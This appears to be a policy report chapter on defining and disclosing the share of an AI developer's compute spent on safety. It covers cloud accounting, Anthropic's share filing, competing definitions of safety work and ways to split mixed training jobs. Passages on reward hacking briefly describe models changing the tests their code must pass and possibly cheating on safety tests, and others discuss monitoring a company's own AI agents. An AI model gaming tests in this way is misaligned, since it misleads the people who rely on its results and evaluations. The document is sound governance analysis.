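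Cloud partners also run developers' models on their own account. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, all sell access to Claude. The developer may be unable to move those chips to research, which is a reason to leave them out of a total meant to show its choices. Payment arrangements differ between companies, so they don't provide a consistent rule for what to count. Anthropic pays for the compute behind these sales and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked 20 percent of the revenue from Microsoft's sales and did not pay for the compute. Since April 2026, it has received no share from Microsoft's hosting of its models. Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting and estimates that the choice could change the totals by around 10 to 25 percent. The simplest remedy is to report partner-run compute on a separate line, which leaves the research figures unchanged.

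When a developer hires a firm to generate training data or test a model, the firm's chips are used for the developer's research, but the developer's own logs may not show it. A total that covers only the developer's own cloud bills will miss this computing time. A rule based on who commissioned the work would include it, along with computing time that a company gives to outside safety researchers. Auditors have to deal with companies that hide such work, but honest companies also need to know whether to count it.

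### What dollars add and lose

Measuring in dollars includes salaries and payments for data, which could raise the safety share a good deal. If a company spent $60 million on chips for safety research and $940 million on chips for capabilities, the safety share would be 6 percent. Adding salaries of $40 million for safety staff and $60 million for other staff would raise it to 9.1 percent (100 ÷ 1,100). Measuring in dollars also requires no conversion ratio, and finance departments already keep the records.

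The drawback is that a dollar buys different amounts of compute depending on the contract. Epoch AI's figures show one-year H100 rentals falling from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, and it estimates that Anthropic paid an average of $1.50 to $2.50 per H100-equivalent hour in 2024. Safety has 5.9 percent of the illustrative company's research compute. If safety jobs ran on chips at $1.50 an hour and capability jobs on chips at $2.50, safety would account for 3.6 percent of spending on that compute (6 ÷ 166). With the prices reversed, it would account for 9.4 percent (10 ÷ 106). Price differences within one company are probably smaller, but they exist. Anthropic buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds what it has, and Tom's Hardware reports that this usually costs more per unit.

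Comparisons between companies also depend on which total is used. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, about 42 percent of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. But OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's data-centre power capacity at the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests several explanations for the difference, including cheaper chips from Google and Amazon and growth late in the year, but does not choose between them.

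Accounting rules can also change when a cost appears. Anthropic recognises its compute costs as the capacity becomes available, Tom's Hardware reports. A company could instead amortise a training run, spreading its cost over the period in which it expects to use the model. Suppose a company spends $100 million on safety and $300 million on other research each quarter, and $1.2 billion on one training run. If it charges the run at once, its safety share is 6.3 percent in that quarter (100 ÷ 1,600) and 25 percent in each of the next three (100 ÷ 400). If it spreads the cost over the four quarters, the share is 14.3 percent each quarter (100 ÷ 700). Both methods give 14.3 percent for the year. Owned data centres would raise a similar problem because companies normally spread the purchase price of buildings and chips over several years.

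### Anthropic's accounts

The best public figures on how a frontier developer divides its compute spending come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. A company must publish an S-1 before selling shares to the public in the United States. Gan's figure, that at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, comes from the accounts in this filing. The term "fungible pool" also comes from the filing.

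Tom's Hardware quotes different wording from the filing, "a single, shared resource across all workloads", which means the same thing. The 73 percent comes from two amounts that Tom's Hardware takes from the filing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, and serving paying customers cost it $2.38 billion. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the spending, which leaves at least 73 percent for everything else. Gan's list of inputs gives a range of 27 to 38 percent for that maximum, and the top of that range would leave only 62 percent.

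| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Tom's Hardware estimated the amounts for free access and for training, research and internal use. By its estimates, the 73 percent includes people who use Claude without paying, so it is not the share that goes to research. It also includes safety research and whatever compute the company's staff use for other work.

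Anthropic's research share may therefore be below 64 percent, the threshold at which Gan's answer about funding changes, although Gan assumes it is above. If free access costs as much as Tom's Hardware allows, and 6 percent of the remaining research compute goes to safety, capability research takes about 62 percent. If free access costs nothing, it takes about 69 percent. The accounts don't show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on.

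They do support the earlier estimate that Anthropic's 6 percent is about 4 percent of all compute, if a dollar buys the same compute in each use and the week in July was typical of the preceding six months. The same 6 percent would have been about 3.1 percent of all compute in the first half of 2025, when research took 52 percent instead of 66. A safety share can therefore stay flat as a percentage of research compute while rising by almost a third as a percentage of all compute.

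Anthropic groups its costs under cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing, with no separate amount for safety research. Compute appears in all three categories. Research and development combines model training, research and internal use, and Anthropic does not disclose how it divides compute among training, research and serving customers. It uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD but gives no percentages for them, so nobody can convert the spending into H100-hours with any confidence.

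Future spending is also hard to total. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that Anthropic left its total commitment blank. Reuters had earlier reported at least $518 billion over a decade, based on a confidential version of the prospectus, and MarketWatch put the total at up to $807 billion. The totals differ partly because some contracts set minimum payments and others only maximums. Anthropic's own figure for minimum purchases, $265.6 billion at the end of June, excludes equipment leases. Rent for the Google-designed chips it leases from Broadcom is about $161 billion alone.

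### The reporting period

A large training run can occupy a good part of a company's chips for weeks. Unless it only displaces other capability work, it lowers the safety share while it lasts, so the reported share depends on the dates the report covers. Suppose that for six weeks of a 13-week quarter the illustrative company raises capabilities research from 64 to 74 points, taking 2 points from safety, 3 from customers and 5 from idle machines. Safety has 2 of 76 research points, or 2.6 percent, during the run and its usual 5.9 percent in the other seven weeks. Adding up the weekly points gives 4.3 percent for the whole quarter (40 ÷ 932).

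A company that could choose which week to report could show more than twice the share it had during the run. Anthropic's estimate covers one week in July, and readers can't tell how representative it is without the weeks on either side. Setting the reporting periods in advance would remove that choice. Dean and Larsen suggest reports every two weeks, which would show the dip and the recovery. A quarterly figure would reveal less to competitors about when runs happen, but moving a run from December to January would still raise one quarter's share and lower the next one's.

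Longer periods distort the share in a different way when a company is growing fast. Gan notes that Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. At that rate, the second half of a year contains twice as much compute as the first. If a company devoted 8 percent of its compute to safety in the first half and 5 percent in the second, its annual figure would be 6 percent ((8 + 2 × 5) ÷ 3), closer to the later level than the simple average of 6.5 percent. Readers could work out how much each half counts toward the annual percentage if the company also published chip-hours for each half.

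## Deciding what counts as safety compute

Researchers disagree about what counts as safety compute, the numerator of the disclosed share. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that the field has gained influence with policymakers and attracts grant money, but that there is no consensus on which research topics belong to it. A disclosure law needs a rule that companies, auditors and readers can apply consistently despite that disagreement.

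Existing proposals offer four kinds of rule. A sole-purpose test counts work that a company does only to reduce risk. A no-benefit test counts work that does not make models more capable. A list names the activities that count. A publication test counts work whose code and results the company makes public. These proposals have other purposes, such as capping capability research or granting tax credits, so their rules must be adapted for a published safety share.

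### Work done only to reduce risk

Some laws apply only to models whose development took more than a stated amount of money or compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier, sets out seven principles for calculating how much money or compute a model's development took. The third lets developers leave out activities "undertaken only for the purpose of reducing risks to society", provided these do not also enhance the model's capabilities. The paper's examples are filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks.

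The exemption is meant to avoid penalizing developers for safety work. Suppose a law applies to models developed with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer uses 1.02 × 10²⁶, of which 3 percent goes to refusal training and security tests. With the exemption, the count falls to about 0.99 × 10²⁶ and the law does not cover the model. Without it, the developer could avoid the law by skipping that work.

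A disclosure law would use the same test. It could read: "Safety compute is compute that a developer uses only to reduce risks to society, in work that does not make its models more capable." Developers would have an incentive to label more work as risk reduction under either law, because doing so lowers their count under a threshold law and raises their safety share under a disclosure law. Casper, Bailey and Schreier acknowledge that no clean line separates safety work from capability work, and that "safetywashing", or presenting capability work as safety work, is common. They would therefore have developers write a rigorous justification for each exempt activity, which an auditor could check. This safeguard would be useful under both kinds of law.

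A narrow test distorts the result more in a disclosure law than in a threshold law. Wrongly refusing an exemption under a threshold law makes the developer's count a few percent too high, but applying the word "only" literally in a disclosure law leaves most safety work out of the figure, because that work also has commercial benefits. A company that trains its model to refuse criminal requests also wants to avoid lawsuits and bad press, and a method that makes a model more honest also makes it a better product. The work most likely to pass the test has no commercial value, unlike much of the safety research that people want companies to do.

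Outsiders also can't observe why a company runs a job, because chips perform the same calculations whatever the reason. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, the company's log of each research job would include its owner, the code and datasets, the time window and links to any agent that started it. An auditor could tell from this record that a team ran hacking tasks on a half-trained model, but not whether the team wanted to know if the model was too dangerous to release or which skills to train next. A written justification helps more if the team files it before the job runs, because by the end the team knows which explanation would suit the company best.

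### Work that does not advance capability

Dean and Larsen classify compute by its effects instead of the motives behind it. They define capabilities compute as compute with "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also helps safety. This definition suits their aim of limiting capability research.

Some of the remaining research is not safety research. For example, testing a new layout for a chat application improves neither capability nor safety. A cap on capability work only requires separating that work from everything else, but a safety share also requires separating safety work from ordinary product work. A drafter could write: "Safety compute is compute that a developer uses to reduce harm from AI models, in work that has no positive effect on the capability of any model."

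The word "any" makes this very strict, because almost any experiment on a model could teach researchers something useful for training the next one. Dean and Larsen use looser words elsewhere. They describe non-capabilities research as having "minimal" capability externalities (effects on capability beyond the work's own aim), and they count internal inference as safety if it has no "significant" ones. In their illustrative company, research takes 68 points of compute, of which 4 go to non-capabilities research. Suppose all 4 points are safety work, but half of that work has a slight effect on capability. Suppose also that 3 of the points under capabilities are safety projects with a moderate effect, short of significant.

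| Wording | Safety compute | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| No positive effect on capability | 2 points | 2.9% |
| Minimal effect | 4 points | 5.9% |
| No significant effect | 7 points | 10.3% |

Dean and Larsen accept that a precise definition is hard to give, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't use its non-capabilities compute for work that greatly advances capability. That is reasonable for a cap, since misplacing 2 or 3 points out of 68 would barely change the pace of research. But adding the same few points to a published safety share would more than triple it.

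Another difficulty with a test based on effects is that effects can appear late. Suppose a company counts an interpretability project as safety compute in 2026, and a year later uses one of its findings to choose better training data. The project has now advanced capability, so under this test the company should revise its 2026 figure. If the law required such revisions, no figure would ever be final. If the law instead judged each project by what the company knew when it reported, the figures would be stable, but a company that never looked for capability benefits could report more safety compute than one that looked and found them.

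### Lists of activities

A list avoids both motives and forecasts. Westover and Sheffield sort a company's work into categories and decide for each category whether it counts as a capabilities activity. Like Dean and Larsen, they want to limit capability research, and they set three requirements for a definition:

- Cutting the compute that goes to capabilities activities should substantially slow AI progress.
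- This should remain true when companies adjust or reframe their work to avoid the label.
- The definition should be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on where an activity belongs, even if they disagree about how much it helps capability.

Westover and Sheffield point out that a definition which treats everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three. They prefer a narrower one because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety and keeps models available to outside users, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. Their exempt categories include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If experts found these too hard to judge, Westover and Sheffield would consider removing them from the exemptions.

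That fallback would be useless for a disclosure law, because if no safety activity were exempt, every company's safety share would be zero. The first requirement also needs a substitute, for example that a company can raise its reported share only by doing more safety work. The other two carry over unchanged, and a regulator could test the third before any law took effect. It could give several experts the same 100 project descriptions, have each classify them independently, and see how often they agree. If they agreed on only 60, the list would need more work.

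Labeling doubtful cases as capabilities, as Westover and Sheffield prefer, would also affect companies' choice of research. A company that wanted to publish a high safety figure would do best to choose safety research so narrow that its own model developers have no use for it.

Another of their rules, more helpful to a drafter, is that it doesn't matter how a definition classifies an activity that uses very little compute. Anthropic's $18,000 project on weak supervisors, for example, would not noticeably change the company's safety share under any definition. A law could therefore let companies label small projects however they like, up to a limit on their combined compute, and apply detailed rules only to large ones. Without that limit, if "small" meant less than 0.05 percent of research compute, a company could split a large programme into 400 pieces and label nearly 20 percent of its research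 without scrutiny.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has written a list for a different purpose. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25 percent US tax credit for companies that invest in research in eight areas:

- AI governance, meaning oversight frameworks and risk management
- AI security, meaning protection against attacks and unauthorised access
- AI safety, meaning robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
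- Bias and fairness
- AI alignment
- Transparency, which includes interpretability
- Data privacy
- Human-AI collaboration

Such a list is quick to apply, because someone in a finance department could sort most projects without proving a motive or predicting an effect. But it can be too broad in some places and too narrow in others. ARI describes the last area as research on effective ways for people and AI to interact, which could cover much of the design work on a coding assistant. Yet none of the eight areas names testing a model before release, even though one of ARI's main examples of the problem is a report that OpenAI rushed the safety evaluations of GPT-4o in 2024. A company would have to classify its tests as governance or safety and hope that the tax authorities agreed. Contested entries such as bias and fairness could also attract legal challenges.

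Lists also go out of date. ARI's has no entry for monitoring AI agents, although Anthropic now has tens of thousands of them working at once on a single internal platform. ARI wants the credit to expire after ten years, which is a long time for a list of AI research topics to stay accurate. It would leave the definitions to the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service, which may consult other agencies, so that officials could revise them without a new law. Casper, Bailey and Schreier recommend that regulators review accounting standards regularly, for example every three or six months. But each revision would make a company's figures harder to compare over time. If officials added agent monitoring to the list and a company's share went from 5 to 8 percent, readers couldn't tell whether the company had done anything new. Companies would need to report under both the old and new lists for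 at least one period.

### Work that the company publishes

The AI Futures Project based its floor on published work because it doubts that a regulator can reliably tell safety research from capability research. A company knows far more about its own work than a regulator does.

If a company uses its published allocation to find a cheaper way to train models, it pays for all of the compute and its competitors get the method free. If it had done the same research in private, it would have kept the advantage. A company that wants to get ahead therefore has a reason to keep capability research out of the published allocation, so nobody has to check whether the research is labeled correctly.

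Publication weakens the incentive to mislabel projects but doesn't remove it, because the company can still use the cheaper method. A published capability discovery also helps every other developer, including foreign ones, so a mislabelled project could speed up AI progress more than a secret one. The AI Futures Project's low starting floor of about 5 percent limits this risk at first.

The publication test works even less well for developers that already release their models for anyone to download. Publication is part of their business, and they could publish their code as well, so a rule that counted all published work would let them report a large training run as safety compute. A disclosure law would have to require both a safety purpose and publication: "Safety compute is compute that a developer uses for research on reducing harm from AI models, if it publishes the code and results."

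Full publication would have a cost. If a company had to publish every piece of code and every intermediate output, it might keep its production code and best algorithms out of safety experiments so that they didn't leak. Safety researchers would then work with simpler or older systems, and their findings might not apply to the models that the company actually sells. The AI Futures Project calls this a trade-off between making the rule easy to enforce and keeping the research relevant. Its tentative solution has several parts:

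1. The company publishes the results of every job that runs on the safety allocation.
2. It publishes all the code except for exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
3. Safety researchers can ask outside auditors to allow further redactions case by case.
4. The auditors have full access to the records and make sure that the company publishes any capability progress.

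The fourth part brings back the distinction the test was meant to avoid, because auditors can't check for capability progress unless they can recognise it. But they only have to do so for work a company wants to redact, which should be a much smaller job than classifying everything.

Some valuable safety work should stay private whatever the auditors allow. If a test shows that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, publishing the details could help someone do it. Publishing the weak points of a misuse classifier or of a company's defences against theft could likewise help someone exploit them. Under a publication test, this work would not count as safety compute, so a company trying to raise its share would have a reason to move chips to research that it can publish. In one version of its plan, the AI Futures Project goes further and suggests that a government could ban safety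 research outside the published allocation, as part of an option that restricts which models may carry out AI research. Confidential safety research would then be illegal unless the auditors' redactions covered it.

The law also needs to specify when compute counts. A company may finish a project in March and publish it in November. If the law counts compute when it is used, the company gets credit for work it may never publish. If the law counts compute on publication, the November report includes chip-hours from a much earlier period, when the company's total compute was probably smaller. A workable compromise would be to count the compute provisionally when it is used and make the company subtract it if the work isn't published within, say, a year.

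The AI Futures Project considers one alternative to be competitive with its own proposal. In this alternative, outside auditors would check that a company uses its safety allocation for safety research. They would also estimate how much the company would gain by putting any capability insights from that research into its frontier models, and the floor would move up or down with the estimates. Confidential research could then count, but the drafter would still have to define safety research.

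### The same work under each rule

Seven kinds of work cause most of the difficulty. They include interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, the daily running of misuse classifiers and the monitoring of a company's own agents. The other three need a short explanation:

- In preference training, people or another AI model compare possible answers, and the model learns to give the kind that they prefer. This makes it more polite and less likely to help criminals, and also more useful.
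- Reward hacking happens when a model gets a high score in training without doing the task, for example by changing the tests that its code is supposed to pass. A fix makes the model more trustworthy and also better at the task.
- Security against theft protects a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, from rivals and foreign states.

Read literally, the rules treat this work as follows.

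| Work | Sole purpose | No capability benefit | ARI's list | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | No, it also improves the product | No | Yes, as alignment | Only if the company reveals its training method |
| Interpretability | Usually | Yes, until a finding improves training | Yes, as transparency | Yes, with some redactions |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Yes | Yes, unless the scores guide training | Unclear | In part, since some results would help attackers |
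| Fixes for reward hacking | No | No | Yes, as alignment | Only if the company shares the fix with rivals |
| Running misuse classifiers | Yes | Yes | No, the list covers research | No |
| Monitoring internal agents | Doubtful, it also protects the company | Doubtful, it lets the company use more agents | No, the list covers research | No |
| Security against theft | No, it also protects company property | Yes | Yes, as AI security | No, since details would help thieves |

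To see how much these differences matter, suppose a company uses 1,000 units of compute in total, including all seven kinds of work. It uses 50 units for preference training, 10 for interpretability, 15 for dangerous-capability tests, 20 for fixes to reward hacking, 40 for classifiers, 20 for monitoring agents and 5 for security. Assume that doubtful and unclear cases don't count, and that the company publishes its interpretability research and a third of its tests, but no training methods.

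| Rule | What counts | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Sole purpose | Interpretability, tests, classifiers | 6.5% |
| No capability benefit | Interpretability, tests, classifiers, security | 7.0% |
| ARI's list | Preference training, interpretability, reward hacking, security | 8.5% |
| Publication | Interpretability, a third of the tests | 1.5% |
| Everything | All seven | 16.0% |

The sole-purpose test and ARI's list give similar figures, but the only work that counts under both is interpretability, which accounts for just 1 percent of the total. If one company reported 6.5 percent under the first rule and another reported 8.5 percent under the second, the two figures would describe almost entirely different work, but readers would probably conclude that the second company was slightly more careful.

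The case for counting fixes to reward hacking as safety work is strong, because a model that cheats on its training tests may also cheat on its safety tests. But companies also want these fixes because customers don't want code that only appears to work, so both the sole-purpose test and the no-benefit test exclude this research. Preference training is harder to classify. Much of it aims to make answers more helpful, and only the part that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests resembles the examples that Casper, Bailey and Schreier give. Developers would still need a way to divide a single training run that serves both purposes.

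Classifiers and monitors raise a different problem because the compute they use grows with the activity they check. An example from Dean and Larsen shows this, though they don't discuss it. When they move compute away from capability research, the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent of the total, and the share used by safeguard classifiers rises almost in proportion, from 4 to 11 percent. If classifiers count as safety, the company's safety share of all compute rises from 8 to 22 percent. Half of that increase comes from safety research and half from having more customer traffic to check.

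If monitoring AI agents counts as safety compute, a company can report more safety compute because it did more capability research. Suppose a company uses one unit of compute on monitoring for every 20 units its agents use. If it doubles the compute used by agents working on capability research from 200 to 400 units, its monitoring compute rises from 10 to 20 units. The company deserves credit for monitoring the new agents, since leaving them unmonitored would be worse, but a reader who saw only the increase in safety compute would not guess its cause.

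The simplest solution is to report the daily running of classifiers and monitors on a separate line from research. Dean and Larsen already give safeguard classifiers their own category. Their logs would also record monitoring as a separate type of work and identify the job each monitor watches, so a company could separate the monitoring of capability projects from the rest. Research on a better monitor would still count as research. How to classify security against theft matters less, because guarding a model probably takes far fewer chips than training it, and Westover and Sheffield's rule about small uses of compute lets a drafter be generous in counting it.

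### Why companies would label too much

Once a safety share is public, a company can raise it substantially by relabelling a small part of a large category. If Dean and Larsen's illustrative company relabelled one-sixteenth of its 64 points of capability research as safety, its safety compute would double from 4 to 8 points and its safety share of research compute would rise from 5.9 to 11.8 percent, with no change to the research itself. To get the same increase honestly, the company would have to move 4 points of compute from other teams to safety.

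Before a company publishes the share of its compute spent on safety, a project's label has few consequences, and staff may not bother to give it one. Once the figure is public, someone has to ask each team how much of its work is for safety. A team working on reward hacking can truthfully answer "all of it". The next year, a manager who wants more chips might describe a project on model accuracy as honesty research, which would be partly true. Dean and Larsen list misclassifying capabilities compute as safety compute among the attacks that worry them most, and note that it can happen without explicit deception as people begin to aim for the number. They recommend that companies state in their reports that they are not misclassifying compute.

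Under ARI's tax credit, a company could gain up to $10 million for every $40 million of existing work it relabelled as safety. However, ARI would require a company's qualifying spending to exceed the previous year's. The relabelled work would become part of the next year's baseline, so the company could profit from relabelling again only by finding more work to relabel. A published safety share would have no such limit. Relabelled projects would raise the figure in every later report, and after a year or two outsiders would forget that the figure had once been lower for the same work.

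Under a publication test, a company that calls a project safety research has to share the results with its rivals, so it will hesitate to relabel its best capability work. It may even leave real safety research out of its count to protect a trade secret. A law could get some of the same deterrent effect with less burden on companies by requiring them to describe their largest safety projects in public, without the code. Dean and Larsen suggest something similar. Each report would describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to appear. Outside researchers could then see what the company calls safety work and object to the doubtful cases.

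It would help to settle the definition before the figures start to change. Anthropic says it would expect its measurements to change if companies coordinated to slow frontier development. If its safety share then rose, readers would want to know whether the definition had stayed the same. As with chip-conversion ratios, a company that changes a definition should recalculate its earlier figures or, if it no longer has the records, report new figures under both definitions.

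### An illustrative clause

The following wording combines parts of all four approaches. It is an illustration and does not come from any bill.

> "Safety compute" means compute that a developer uses for work whose main purpose is to reduce serious harm that AI models may cause to the public. The developer must record this purpose before the work begins. Each report must describe the developer's largest safety projects and state separately the compute used for (a) research and testing with no known benefit to capability, (b) research and testing with a known benefit to capability, and (c) the routine running of classifiers and monitors.

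The clause replaces "only" with "main", so a project can count even if it also helps the business. It requires three figures because no single figure would suit every reader. In the 1,000-unit example, interpretability and dangerous-capability tests would go under (a), at 2.5 percent, fixes for reward hacking under (b), at 2 percent, and classifiers and monitors under (c), at 6 percent. Preference training meant mainly to make answers more useful would not count, nor would security meant mainly to protect the company's property. Readers who think spillover disqualifies a project could ignore (b). The clause also borrows from the publication test by requiring descriptions of the largest projects, but confidential work still counts.

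"Main" looks like the weakest word, because two honest managers could disagree about a project's main purpose. But the damage is limited. If a company stretches the word to include a capability project, the project should appear under (b), where readers can discount it, and its description may appear in the report.

The word "known" is weaker because it decides whether a project goes under (a) or (b), and the company controls what it knows. A company could truthfully put a new training method under (a) if it had never checked whether the method also made its models more capable. Changing "known" to "likely" would prevent this, but someone would have to judge what is likely. The auditors in the AI Futures Project's alternative would make that kind of estimate, and they would need enough access to the company's research to see what its model developers could do with the results.

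## Dividing experiments and training runs that serve two purposes

A definition of safety compute applies to a type of work, but companies log compute by job, and one job can include both safety work and other work. For example, a training run that makes a model better at programming may also teach it to refuse criminal requests. A disclosure law therefore needs a rule for dividing mixed jobs. It must also cover the many jobs that never lead to a released model, because these use most research compute.

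### How much research compute goes to experiments

The best-known estimate concerns OpenAI in 2024. Press reports said that the company spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute, and that the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which put the full cost of research compute in 2024 at $2 billion. It could not tell how OpenAI distinguished training from research, so it combined them into $5 billion for research and development. It then estimated that about $500 million went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. By that estimate, the other 90 percent went to experiments, synthetic data (training data that a model generates), basic research and the trial runs that prepare for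 a final run.

The estimate is rough. The press reports drew on investor documents from September 2024, which could only project the last quarter of the year. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The run would have cost about $130 million with every input at its low end and about $1.2 billion with every input at its high end. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of $5 billion.

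Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since given firmer totals because they had to disclose their research compute spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those totals with estimates of what the companies' final runs cost. Final runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million. Excluding the final runs of MiniMax's Hailuo video models lowers its share to about 12 percent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked elsewhere, which fits MiniMax's figure but not Z.ai's. Anthropic's share filing does not provide a newer American figure because it does not separate final runs from experiments.

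### What a count of final runs leaves out

Rules that apply above a compute threshold usually cover the training of one model. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to a post by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Since then, developers have begun using significant amounts of compute for synthetic data, models that score answers, training one model on another's outputs, and teaching models to reason after pre-training.

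A safety share that covered only final runs would have a worse gap, because much safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute in a month, as follows.

| Work | Compute | Part that serves safety |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 50 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 20 | 5, for training honesty and refusals |
| Capability experiments | 20 | 0 |
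| Interpretability and oversight experiments | 6 | 6 |
| Evaluations | 4 | 2, for testing dangerous capabilities |
| Total | 100 | 13 |

If the pre-training and reinforcement learning belong to one final run, that run takes 70 percent of the month's research compute. This is far above Epoch AI's annual estimates, as expected in a month when a company is training a major model. If the company reported only on final runs, its safety share would be 7.1 percent (5 ÷ 70). That figure would stay the same even if the company cancelled all its interpretability work and tests for danger.

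Leaving out only the capability experiments would produce the opposite error, raising the share from 13 to 16.3 percent (13 ÷ 80) because the total would be smaller.

### Defining an experiment

A statute could define the term as follows.

"Experiment compute" means all compute a developer uses for research on AI models, except the final training run of a model it releases. It includes failed runs, runs stopped early, repeated runs, every version in a parameter search, generating and filtering training data, and building and testing practice tasks.

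A developer may not know when it starts a run whether it will release the resulting model. Denain and Wu group unreleased models with exploration, so a run could change category after the developer publishes its report. This does little harm as long as the total used to calculate the safety share includes both experiments and final runs, because the share is then the same in either category.

A disclosure rule needs to mention failed runs explicitly because a company could otherwise leave them out of the total. If 5 of the 20 units of capability experiments crashed and the company dropped them, its safety share would rise from 13 to 13.7 percent (13 ÷ 95). "Failed" is also ambiguous, because it could describe a job that crashed or an experiment that successfully showed an idea doesn't work.

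Researchers repeat runs to check that a result is not due to chance, for example by training the same small model five times from different random starting points. In a parameter search, they train many versions with different settings, such as how much the model adjusts after each batch of data, and keep the best. All of these runs use compute, so companies should count all of them. A company that counted every version of its safety experiments but only the best version of its capability experiments would overstate the share of compute it spends on safety.

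Synthetic data is harder to classify because a company may generate it months before training on it, perhaps for several models. The simplest rule is to count the compute when the data is generated, based on its planned use, and to require a correction if the company later uses the data for something else. The log that Dean and Larsen propose would help, since it would record whether the outputs of a company's internal models feed into training.

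Practice tasks are the exercises a model trains on during reinforcement learning, such as a programming problem with an automatic checker. Developers first run models on draft tasks to find out whether the tasks are solvable and whether a model can cheat the checker. Dean and Larsen class a model's attempts during reinforcement learning as internal inference, along with evaluations and coding agents. A statute that defined research as "training" could therefore miss both the test runs on draft tasks and much of the reinforcement learning.

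The unit should be chip-hours, including hours when a job's chips are idle. Denain and Wu warn that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. Suppose pre-training runs at 30 percent of the chips' peak speed and everything else at 10 percent. If the company counted calculations instead of chip-hours, its safety share would fall from 13 to 6.5 percent, although the work was the same.

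### Four ways to divide a mixed job

The invented company's reinforcement learning run and batch of evaluations each serve two purposes. A law could count such a job as safety work only if safety is its sole purpose, count it if safety is its main purpose, count the proportion that serves safety, or count only the extra compute and effort that safety required.

Under a sole-purpose rule, a job counts only if all of it serves safety, so the company counts 6 units and reports 6 percent. Dean and Larsen's definition of capabilities compute treats mixed work similarly. The records are simple. For each job it counts, the company needs the code, the data, a statement of purpose and a list of any later jobs that used the results. But the rule gives no credit for the 7 units of safety work inside the mixed jobs. A company could get that credit by running its tests for danger as a separate job, without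 changing the tests.

A main-purpose rule counts a whole job as safety work if more than half of it serves safety. Reinforcement learning doesn't count, because only a quarter of it serves safety. The evaluations are split evenly, so the safety share is 6 percent if ties count as capability and 10 percent if they count as safety. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company treated compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, and called its figures conservative for that reason. A main-purpose rule requires developers to record each job's purposes and their relative weight before the job runs.

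A proportional rule divides each job between its purposes, so the company counts 5 units of the reinforcement learning and 2 of the evaluations, and reports 13 percent. To do this, it must label the tasks inside a job and measure the chip-hours each kind uses. Counting tasks alone could overstate the safety share, because refusing a criminal request takes a sentence or two while a programming task may take hours. Honesty and refusal tasks could be 40 percent of the tasks but only 25 percent of the chip-hours. Dividing by the number of tasks would then credit the company with 8 units of the reinforcement learning instead of 5 and raise its reported share to 16 percent.

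An extra-cost rule counts only the compute the company would have saved by leaving out the safety part. Suppose the 20 units of reinforcement learning consist of 12 for ordinary tasks, 4 for honesty and refusals, and 4 for shared work, such as saving copies of the model. Dropping the safety tasks would save 4 units. A proportional rule would also count a quarter of the shared work, for a total of 5. If the evaluations include 1 unit of shared work, dropping the tests for danger would save 1.5 units. Under the extra-cost rule, the company would report 11.5 percent.

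| Rule | Counted from reinforcement learning | Counted from evaluations | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole purpose | 0 | 0 | 6% |
| Main purpose, ties to capability | 0 | 0 | 6% |
| Extra cost | 4 | 1.5 | 11.5% |
| Proportional | 5 | 2 | 13% |
| Whole job if any part serves safety | 20 | 4 | 30% |

The last row shows the share a company could report if a law referred to compute "used for safety" and the company read that phrase generously. Under that reading, the share could rise to 100 percent of the base. If the company screened its pre-training data for instructions on making weapons, and the screening was part of the pre-training job, the other 50 units would count too and the share would reach 80 percent.

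Counting only the extra resources suits safety measures that a company adds to work it would do anyway. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) gives one such figure. If the overhead is a percentage of the compute used for the monitored work, then every 100 units of that compute need 20 more for monitoring, and monitoring's share of the total is 16.7 percent (20 ÷ 120), not 20 percent.

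The method works less well inside a training run, because nobody runs the version without the safety part. The company would have to estimate how much compute that version would use, perhaps from smaller runs with and without the safety tasks. It could also choose which part to treat as the addition. If it said that the run existed for honesty training and the ordinary tasks were extra, all the shared work would count as safety. Doing the same with the evaluations would bring the total to 16.5 percent.

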